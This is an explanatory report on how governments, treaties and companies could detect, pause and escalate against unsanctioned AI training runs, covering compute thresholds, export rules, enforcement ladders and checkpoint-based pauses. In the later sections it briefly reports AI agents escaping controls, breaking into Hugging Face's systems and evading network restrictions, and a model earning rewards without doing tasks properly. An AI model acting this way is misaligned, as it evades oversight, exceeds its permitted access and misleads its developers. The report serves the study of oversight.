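# Graduated responses to unsanctioned AI training runs and compute

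## What makes a training run or data centre unsanctioned?

An unsanctioned training run is a computation that produces or improves an AI model in breach of a treaty limit, a law, a licence condition or a valid order to stop. A data centre is unsanctioned if it hosts such a run or operates chips that its customers have no right to use. Responses range from ignoring the violation to destroying the hardware. In between, a government can send inspectors or order a pause, a cloud provider can suspend an account, and a supplier can stop deliveries. A graduated response is a set of such measures ordered by severity, with rules for moving up and down. The measures available in a given case depend on what the run needs, who supplies it, and which rule the run breaks.

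### What a run needs

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The model processes a batch of data, software measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. "Training run" here covers all of these stages. Because hardware in large clusters fails often, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume.

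Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. It takes far less hardware than training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. Restrictions on training therefore become much less relevant once a dangerous model exists, which is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference separately. Training and inference do overlap somewhat, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, which is inference done for the purpose of training.

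The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Laws and proposals use this number to set compute thresholds, above which a run is banned, monitored or subject to reporting. The best-known threshold in force, in the EU's AI Act, is 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and three thousand chips would need a little over three months. A run ten times larger would need thirty thousand chips for the same period.

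Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so thirty thousand of them can draw about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. A run of this size needs a purpose-built hall with its own high-capacity grid connection. By comparison, training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, according to earlier work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari also reports that the training compute of frontier systems, the most capable of their time, has doubled about every six months.

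The chips must also work as one machine. After each training step they exchange their corrections to the weights before the next step can begin, which requires very fast links between them, called the interconnect. Inference moves much less data in and out, just users' questions and the answers to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference to propose a restriction on networking. Groups of, say, 128 chips would keep fast links among themselves but have a slow connection to the outside, sufficient for text but not for the corrections that training must share. Such groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large run. The paper warns, however, that advances in distributed training may let several sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Developers would seldom choose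 that arrangement unless they had something to hide.

These physical needs explain why so many proposals target compute rather than data or algorithms. Ansari describes compute as detectable, because large runs need buildings and power; excludable, because a seller or a state can withhold advanced chips; and quantifiable, because it can be measured in FLOP. Detectability is limited, because electricity readings can reveal a large cluster but are not enough on their own to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari also found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

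### Who controls a run

A developer that trains on its own chips, in its own building and its own country, is a fairly simple target because only one company and one government are involved. Renting chips complicates this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but apparently could rent time on them in nearby countries. The table breaks down an invented arrangement of this type by the parties that each control part of the run.

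| Party | What it controls | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | New chips, spare parts, firmware and software updates | A US company |
| Owner of the hardware | The right to sell, move or lease the machines | A leasing firm in Singapore |
| Data-centre operator | The building, its cooling and physical access to the machines | A Malaysian company |
| Electricity supplier | The grid connection | A Malaysian utility |
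| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, remote access and the allocation of chips | A Singaporean company |
| Tenant (the customer who rents the capacity) | Code, data, weights and checkpoints | A Chinese AI developer |
| Host state | Law, courts and police at the site | Malaysia |
| Tenant's home state | The tenant's headquarters, staff and assets | China |

One company often fills several of these roles. The largest cloud providers own their chips, run their buildings and rent out the computing power. Where the roles are separate, the operator can shut off the machines but may not know what they compute, while the tenant knows what they compute and may keep its checkpoints in another country. The United States is neither host nor home state in this example. The whole arrangement was designed around its export rules, and it can influence the run through the chips.

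American regulators have started to write rules with these divisions in mind. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It places duties on the exporter of the chips and, if the use of a data centre later changes, on the centre's owner, its operator or any other party making the transfer. The rule also covers companies outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule takes into account not only the tenant but also the company for which the tenant trains a model. The law firm also advises those who finance data centres to check their exposure.

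### Four kinds of unsanctioned activity

**A run above a treaty limit** is still hypothetical, because no treaty limits training. Ansari places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Suppose two states agreed on a ceiling and one then spread a larger run across a dozen unremarkable sites. The violator would be a government or a company under its protection, and the host state, the operator and the electricity supplier would probably all be on the violator's side. Scher and Thiergart design their verification measures against this sort of adversary, a well-resourced state. Such a state is the hardest adversary to counter with any measure short of force.

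**Some unsanctioned runs defy a domestic order or licensing law.** The developer continues after its own government has told it to stop, or starts without a legally required permit. For example, a laboratory might keep fine-tuning a large model during a statutory pause. In the nearest real case, the company obeyed the order, which concerned the use of finished models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to Anthropic's own account, as relayed in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two models stopped on 12 June because of export-control restrictions, the government lifted these on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. A government can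 use its courts and police against a domestic developer, which makes gentle measures far more credible than they would be against a foreign state.

**Chips used by a customer barred under export controls.** Since 19 November 2026, the US rule has required a licence when covered chips go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. If a Chinese developer began renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia next month without a licence in place, that use would clearly be unsanctioned.

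The legal status of older rentals is disputed. The agency now holds that its October 2023 rule already covered them, which would make such services violations all along. But WilmerHale quotes earlier advice from the agency that providing computational capacity fell outside the export regulations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. A 2025 training run on rented compute could therefore be lawful or unsanctioned, depending on whose reading prevails. Anyone planning to impose escalating penalties will probably spend some of the available time arguing about whether a violation occurred.

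**Compute used without its owner's permission.** The familiar form is theft, such as when an intruder uses a stolen password to start hundreds of chips on another company's cloud account. In 2026 AI agents, systems that act through software without constant human supervision, became a second possible culprit. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the office of US Senator Bernie Sanders had cited incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controls, accessed outside systems without authorisation or operated beyond their intended functions. Such access is still some way from an unsanctioned training run, which would require an agent to hold enough chips for long enough to improve a model. As the victim, the hardware's owner will normally want the run stopped, so the difficulty is noticing it in time. Negotiation is of little use against an intruder,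 and if the culprit is an AI agent, it is unclear who should receive a formal notice.

### Does anyone need permission to train?

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have required developers to get permission just to start a training run, so much of the debate about unsanctioned runs concerns rules that do not yet exist.

The evidence is firmest for the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. In the US, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold but did not require them to get approval, and a later order revoked it in January 2025. CNA noted that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. The government's pre-release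 review of frontier models, which the president ordered in June 2026, is voluntary, as is the accord on safety policies and audits that six technology companies signed at the White House in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Developers who cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to start a run. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari observes that all three systems rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, so even a regulator with a threshold may learn of a run only from the company behind it. It is less certain that no approval is required in China, South Korea and the individual American states, because their AI laws differ in detail and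 one of them could contain a narrow approval duty.

The November export rule comes closest to a permit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries. Data centres that already sold them capacity above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. A large run by a Chinese developer that rents American chips abroad therefore depends on somebody holding a US licence. But the requirement is based on the customer's nationality and the capacity on offer, not on the size or danger of the run. By the rough arithmetic above, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers clusters much smaller than a frontier run would use, while an American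 company training a model a thousand times larger at home needs no licence under it.

A general requirement exists only as a proposal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune covered systems of 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes federal approval before deployment, whereas *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins,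 2026) describes permits to work on advanced AI at all. Only the second would be a licence to train. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September. The November elections gave Democrats an incoming majority, but Wilkins thinks it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill.

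## Why respond in steps, and how much time is there to climb them?

Scholars of regulation have long argued that a government should not start with its harshest measure, and arms-control treaties generally provide for gentler steps first. But the scholars had nursing homes, mines and fisheries in mind, and the treaties deal with uranium and chemical stockpiles, where a violation tends to last for years. A training run can finish in weeks, so some of the arguments for a gradual response may not apply to unsanctioned runs.

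### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite set out the standard theory, which pictures an agency's sanctions as a pyramid. At the base, inspectors try to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes fines, then prosecutes. After that it can temporarily close the plant or suspend the firm's licence, and at the tip it can revoke the licence. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there. The agency climbs while the firm resists and comes back down when it cooperates, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

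The case for starting with mild responses rests partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork among nursing homes and other regulated businesses. Some managers cared only about money, some about doing the job properly, and many about both. Punishing first insults the conscientious managers and teaches them to resist, while never punishing invites the others to cheat. Persuasion also takes less of an agency's time, since mine inspectors who prosecute at the first opportunity spend more time in court than in mines. The book cites Chester Bowles, who worked in American price control during the Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat. Those proportions make sense for thousands of shops, but only a few companies can train frontier models, and a single evader among them may be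 enough to defeat the rule.

The middle layers make enforcement credible. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's owners know that. A state whose only answer to an unsanctioned run is an air strike has the same problem. A developer that exceeds a limit by 10% can be fairly confident that nobody will bomb it, so the threat doesn't deter small violations, or large ones that begin small.

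Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a severe sanction at the top makes persuasion at the bottom work better, but their evidence for this is thinner. In a survey of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them and relied on quiet pressure. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the rest. Braithwaite later withdrew part of the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014). Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues had found that nonviolent resistance to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing made it less effective. Braithwaite concluded that violence at the top of a pyramid can undermine the steps below, although he did not rule it out as a last resort. Resistance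 to a regime is very different from a dispute over a data centre, but the finding is a reason not to assume that threatening to destroy a data centre makes its owner more willing to let inspectors in.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, came to a related view by studying people who share irrigation systems, forests and other limited resources. Governments did not always manage these better than the users did. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* gives her list of features common to long-lived arrangements, which includes graduated sanctions. Other users, or officials who answer to them, are likely to penalise a user who breaks a rule, and the penalty depends on the seriousness and context of the offence. People tend to follow burdensome rules as long as they believe that most others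 do too. A light first penalty shows users that rule-breaking is noticed, without driving out someone who made a mistake.

The same list includes monitors who are at least partly accountable to the users, and rapid, low-cost local ways to settle disputes. Neither exists for AI training across borders. A light penalty for a first offence also makes sense only if that offence is survivable. A farmer who takes too much water one week can take less the next, but nobody can undo a training run once copies of the finished model's weights have spread.

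### Escalation between states

Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have their own ladders, and recent cases show how fast states climb them.

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If its Director General reports a breach, its Board of Governors calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can also suspend the agency's assistance. In principle this could take a few weeks, but questions about nuclear material at undeclared sites in Iran had been open for more than six years before the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, explains that the Board had "deliberated for years" before the finding and then delayed its report to the Security Council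 to give Iran time to change course.

The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council only after another vote on 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that 23 members voted in favour and three against, with eight abstentions, and that the Council is unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it. Israel had begun bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 finding, and the United States soon joined in. By using force, they skipped most of the ladder. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or accounted for its enriched uranium, so the agency can no longer monitor that material.

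Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, is more explicit about its steps. The treaty's Executive Council asks a member to correct a problem by a set date. If the member fails, the conference of all members can suspend its rights until it complies. The conference can recommend collective measures in response to serious damage to the treaty's purpose, and it must bring particularly grave cases before the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

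Syria is the only member to have lost its rights under this article. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, Syria missed the deadline for three required measures, and in April 2021 the conference took away its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. Syria remained a member. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, note that this was the first such suspension since the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, began work in 1997. According to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure on the Council's list. Member states restored the rights on 9 July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government. Reuters (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic. The suspension was reversible,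 but it lasted five years, and it is hard to credit it with a change that came with a new government.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a much faster mechanism called snapback. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran when it endorsed the deal. Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025) describes how any state in the deal could bring them back by declaring that Iran was not keeping its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which normally lets one member block sanctions, would let one member ensure their return.

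France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to extend the deal, and only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The old sanctions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to a UN note quoted in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025), though member states still had to put them into national law. Iran responded by moving to suspend an agreement it had made with the IAEA, so restoring sanctions weakened inspections, a lower step on the ladder.

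Snapback was quick because the states had agreed on the consequence ten years earlier and made it the default. A treaty on training runs could use the same design, although even 30 days may be too long.

### The steps compared

The table lists the main steps for responding to unsanctioned training, roughly from mildest to most severe. The ratings are rough judgements made on the assumption that the legal power to act already exists. A chip licence is a time-limited cryptographic permission, and a chip stops or slows down without it.

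| Step | Speed | Reversibility | Precision | Side effects | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Days to weeks for an answer | Full | High | Warns a violator to hide evidence | Developer or operator |
| Inspection | Days with prior agreement, otherwise months | Full, except that inspectors cannot unlearn secrets | High | May expose commercial or military information | Operator and host state |
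| Order to pause | Hours to issue | High if checkpoints survive | One run | Idle chips, missed deadlines | Developer, or a court that can compel it |
| Cloud suspension | Minutes to hours | High if the provider keeps the data | One account | Stops the tenant's lawful work too | Cloud provider |
| Fines or sanctions | Weeks to years | Moderate | One company or country | Hurts staff, customers and trade | Courts, banks, other states |
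| Supply cut-off | Months before shortages bite | Moderate | Low | Pushes buyers towards rival suppliers | Chip maker and its government |
| Disconnection from power or networks | Minutes to days | High after an orderly shutdown | Whole site | Cuts off other customers | Operator, utility or host state |
| Refusal of a chip licence | Hours to weeks, until the current licence expires | High | Chip or cluster | An error or stolen key could affect lawful users | Chip maker, and chips with the feature built in |
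| Seizure of hardware | Days to weeks | Moderate | Whole machines | Ends lawful work on the same machines | Host state's police |
| Destruction | Minutes to days, after long preparation | None | Low to moderate | Deaths, retaliation, lost access for inspectors | Nobody at the site |

The more severe measures in this table are not necessarily faster. A cloud provider can suspend an account in an afternoon and restore it the next day, whereas a supply cut-off sounds more drastic but does almost nothing to a run whose chips are already in place. A government that tried every step in order would therefore spend months on sanctions before trying a suspension that takes hours. The quickest measures also depend on a company or host state that is willing to act, and there may be no such party when the run is state-backed and abroad.

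### Acting under doubt

Officials will rarely be certain that a run is unlawful, so they need some idea of how much evidence each step requires. Let p be the probability that the run is a violation, c the harm done by stopping a lawful run, and h the harm avoided by stopping an unlawful one. The expected harm is (1 − p) × c if officials stop the run and p × h if they don't. Under a simple rule from decision theory, stopping the run is the better choice when it has the lower expected harm, which is when p is greater than c/(c + h).

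As an invented example, suppose the harm avoided is $1bn and the suspected run uses 100,000 chips. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, ten idle days cost $60m, so the halt is justified when p exceeds 60/1,060, or about 6%. Destroying the same chips, at $30,000 each, costs $3bn and is justified only when p exceeds 75%. An official who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a violation should therefore halt the run but not destroy the hardware.

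The formula counts the cost of acting only when the run turns out to be lawful, but destroyed chips are a loss either way. If the $3bn counts in both cases, destroying the chips to avoid $1bn of harm is never worthwhile. The formula also compares each measure with doing nothing. If a halt would already prevent 90% of the harm, destruction adds only $100m of benefit for an extra $2.94bn, and the required probability rises to about 97%. Retaliation, deaths and damage to the treaty are also left out unless someone adds them to c.

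The harm, h, is the least reliable estimate in the formula. People who fear that a future model could kill everyone would put h at trillions of dollars or refuse to price it. With h at $1tn, the threshold for destroying the chips falls to about 0.3%, which would justify bombing on little more than a rumour. This seems a reason to distrust the formula at the extremes, and perhaps to require separate and stricter evidence for any irreversible step.

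Even after an alarm, the probability of a violation can be low, because violations are presumably rare and alarms are imperfect. Suppose two of 1,000 large data centres host unsanctioned runs, and a monitoring system catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful sites. On average it will produce 1.8 correct alarms and about ten false ones, so each alarm has only a 15% chance of being right. By the rule above, 15% is enough for a ten-day halt but far too low for destruction. Ten mistaken halts would cost $600m, and the total would grow quickly if the system ran every month with the same error rate.

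An inspection can make a suspected violation much more or less likely. Suppose inspectors find incriminating evidence at 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. Finding it at a site the system has already flagged would raise the probability of a violation from 15% to about 76%. This would probably be a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice under rules the host has accepted in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists such inspections among the ways to find hidden chips, along with supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers.

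Part of the inspectors' work would be checking records. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, verifiers check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 556,000 chip-hours if each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out such a run. The operator could leave far more chip-hours unexplained and still rule out a run five hundred times larger. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could begin visiting sites and counting chips immediately, but that most technical forms of verification need years of development.

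How much doubt to tolerate is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could settle doubts when seismologists were unable to tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. According to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a foreign-policy and defence publication, no technical expert had worked out either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

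According to the article, AI will probably be harder in one respect, because a cluster that trains a commercial model may also serve military or intelligence work, and records of its use could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips. The usual compromise is managed access, under which the host may shield unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still check the suspected breach. However, the more the host shields, the more doubt remains. The article therefore suggests that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Otherwise, they would start arguing about the evidence only after an alarm, when they have the least time.

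### How long a run takes

Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and assume that training uses half of that. (At the 40% more common in practice, all of the following times are a quarter longer.) A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues would begin to prohibit training, then takes:

- about four years on 16 chips;
- 23 days on 1,000 chips;
- under six hours on 100,000 chips.

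A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold, takes 100,000 chips about 116 days. Twice as many chips would take 58 days if the interconnect didn't slow them down.

A large cluster would break a limit of 10^24 FLOP within six hours, too quickly for any inspectorate to respond. But a run can become illegal before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so models somewhat above their limit already exist. If the danger began at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a limit five hundred times lower would give early warning, because the violator would cross it on the first day and still need nearly four months to reach the dangerous level.

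The key interval is the breakout time, which runs from the start of a violation to the point at which stopping it no longer helps. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal limited uranium to keep Iran at least a year from that point and give other states time to notice and respond. A low compute threshold for AI training serves the same purpose.

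The estimate for uranium rests on physical quantities. Murphy reports that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure if enriched further. AI has no comparable measure. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at a given scale more capable each year. A fixed limit on training scale would then leave a shrinking safety margin even if everybody obeyed it. AI progress may also speed itself up, because a good model can help its developers build the next one, whereas a stock of uranium does not speed up further enrichment.

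Breakout can also come before the run ends, because an intermediate checkpoint may already be dangerous and is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send to another country in under half an hour. In other cases the deadline falls later, because a pre-trained model may need months of post-training before it can do anything alarming, and a regulator will seldom know which case it faces.

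### When delay favours the violator

Some of the breakout time is gone before anyone can respond. The detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and when someone with the power to act learns of it. Its length depends on how the evidence arrives. A whistleblower might report a run on its first day, while a quarterly return could arrive after the run was over. Scher and Thiergart doubt that states could reliably spot covert data centres, so they prefer to track the chips from the factory onwards. Spreading a run over many small sites adds another delay, because investigators must first work out that the sites are part of the same run.

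A response succeeds only if detecting the run, deciding on a measure and putting it into effect together take less time than breakout. For the 116-day run, an invented but fairly brisk procedure might go as follows. Operators report chip use monthly, so the first suspicious figures arrive on day 30. Analysts need ten days to examine them. The developer has two weeks to answer a request for information, and the parties take three weeks to arrange and complete an inspection. A council votes two weeks after that, on day 89, which leaves 27 days for the measure to take effect. If the developer obtains two two-week extensions, the vote comes on day 117, after the run has finished.

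The developer in this example has answered letters, asked for clarification and raised reasonable worries about trade secrets, without openly refusing anything. Real procedures have been much slower. After its finding against Iran, the Board took 454 days to report to the Security Council, long enough for almost four such runs in succession. Snapback takes 30 days, a quarter of one run, and 1,000 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP in less time.

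Ayres and Braithwaite discuss work by Langbein and Kerwin, who showed that a firm may gain by delaying compliance to negotiate, even when compliance is cheap. They answer that resistance should push the firm up the pyramid, so that each delay costs it more. This works when the firm is only postponing an expense, such as a new filter on a chimney. It works less well when the delay allows the firm to finish what the rule forbids. A developer that expects a decisive advantage from its model may accept any fine that arrives afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that a graduated threat that fails at first can still succeed later "if the aggressive move takes time".

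The best way to solve this problem is probably to change the order of the steps. A treaty or statute can give a named official standing authority to order an immediate interim halt, before anyone argues about guilt. The developer saves a checkpoint and stops training. Inspectors then arrive, and the slower steps proceed while the chips sit idle, so the developer loses money by delaying and gains nothing.

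Domestic courts already have a similar power. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A halt to a training run might last ten days and lapse unless a council or court renewed it. Starting the halt could require only modest evidence, as the 6% in the example suggests, and each renewal could require stronger evidence.

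Ordering an interim halt before trying the lower steps departs from one common reading of the pyramid. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes a model in which enforcement always begins at the bottom. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes a looser presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail. That presumption can give way when the lower steps would take longer than the training run. An interim halt also carries no finding of guilt, so it need not insult a developer that has done nothing wrong, particularly if the treaty compensates developers for mistaken halts.

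The power is open to abuse. A state that is behind in AI could raise repeated alarms to slow a competitor, and would benefit from each ten-day halt even if inspectors found nothing. An annual quota of halts, or a charge for unfounded requests, would limit this, although negotiators would probably haggle over the number as they did in 1963. An official might also hesitate to stop a $60m operation on a 6% suspicion, even if a halt is justified under the formula, because they would be blamed immediately for a mistake and no one would see the harm they had prevented.

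Legal authority stops chips only if the developer obeys, or if its cloud provider, operator or host state carries out the order. The low evidence threshold also depends on the halt being cheap. If stopping abruptly damaged the run and raised the total cost from $60m to $300m, the official would need a probability of about 23% before acting.

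## What does it take to pause a training run and restart it?

A short pause is a precaution with little downside only if the run can continue afterwards. It usually can, because a deliberate pause uses the same checkpoint software that restores runs after hardware failures. It is harder to stop everything connected with the run, keep the unfinished model out of use, and decide what must change before training resumes.

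### Stopping the run

The operator first decides whether to let the current training step finish, which usually takes only seconds. The chips then write a checkpoint, which contains the weights along with details such as running averages of recent corrections and the position in the training data. For a model with a trillion weights, a full checkpoint in a common format takes up about 14 terabytes, seven times as much as the weights alone. Writing it to storage at 100 gigabytes a second takes under two and a half minutes.

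If someone cuts the power instead, the run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every half hour, 100,000 chips lose at most 50,000 chip-hours, worth $125,000 at $2.50 an hour. An abrupt stop costs much more only if it damages the hardware or the stored data.

While a run is paused, the operator can leave the chips idle, use them for other work or release them. A tenant that releases rented chips may save the rent, but it could wait a long time for another block of the same size with a fast interconnect. Using the chips for other work lowers the cost of the pause but keeps the data centre busy.

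Researchers may also be using the model in other jobs, such as evaluating recent checkpoints, generating training data with them or having them work as agents on the company's own code. OpenAI first stopped this kind of use after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August, about a month after the incident.

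OpenAI has since built a faster off switch called Control Room. It stops further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 about a policy document from 18 November. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

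Someone must also decide when to use the switch. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed a breach.

Before leaving the paused run, the operator should record the time, the last completed step, the jobs stopped and the location of every copy of the weights. A cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, can later show that training resumed from the same checkpoint. At this stage, the operator should also write down the conditions for resuming, because the pressure to relax them will grow with each idle day.

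### Why reinforcement learning is harder to stop

In pre-training the model takes no actions, so nothing remains active once the chips stop. In reinforcement learning, some chips run inference to generate the model's attempts at tasks while others update the weights. Many attempts take place in training environments, which are computer systems where the model can run code and use tools. If the operator stops only the updates, the model stops learning but its agents keep acting, so a pause must also stop inference.

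Some attempts last for hours, and an ordinary checkpoint may not save their half-edited files and open connections. The simplest solution is to discard these attempts and restart them later, which wastes some computation but does no lasting damage.

Reinforcement learning is easier to pause partially, since the operator can withdraw some environments and continue with the rest. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Because the model then trains on fewer environments, a partial pause can change what it learns as well as delay the run.

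A developer can restart a run from a checkpoint earlier than the last one. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, after finding signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, and changed the training environments. At $2.50 per chip-hour, three days of training on 100,000 chips would cost $18m.

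OpenAI went further in September. Instead of restarting the run in which an agent had got around its network restrictions, it planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The abandoned run had already penalised such escapes, and a saved checkpoint is of little use if the developer no longer trusts what the model has learned.

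### The model that remains

A halted run still leaves a usable model at its last checkpoint. If inspectors stopped a 116-day run on day 89, the checkpoint would have had about three-quarters of the planned training. A model's error falls only slowly as training continues, so this checkpoint would probably not be far behind the finished model. Developers usually improve the model noticeably towards the end of pre-training by making the adjustments to its weights smaller, but they could do this from an earlier checkpoint with a small fraction of the original computation. They could then do post-training on another cluster. A checkpoint from reinforcement learning needs even less work, because the model can already follow instructions and use tools.

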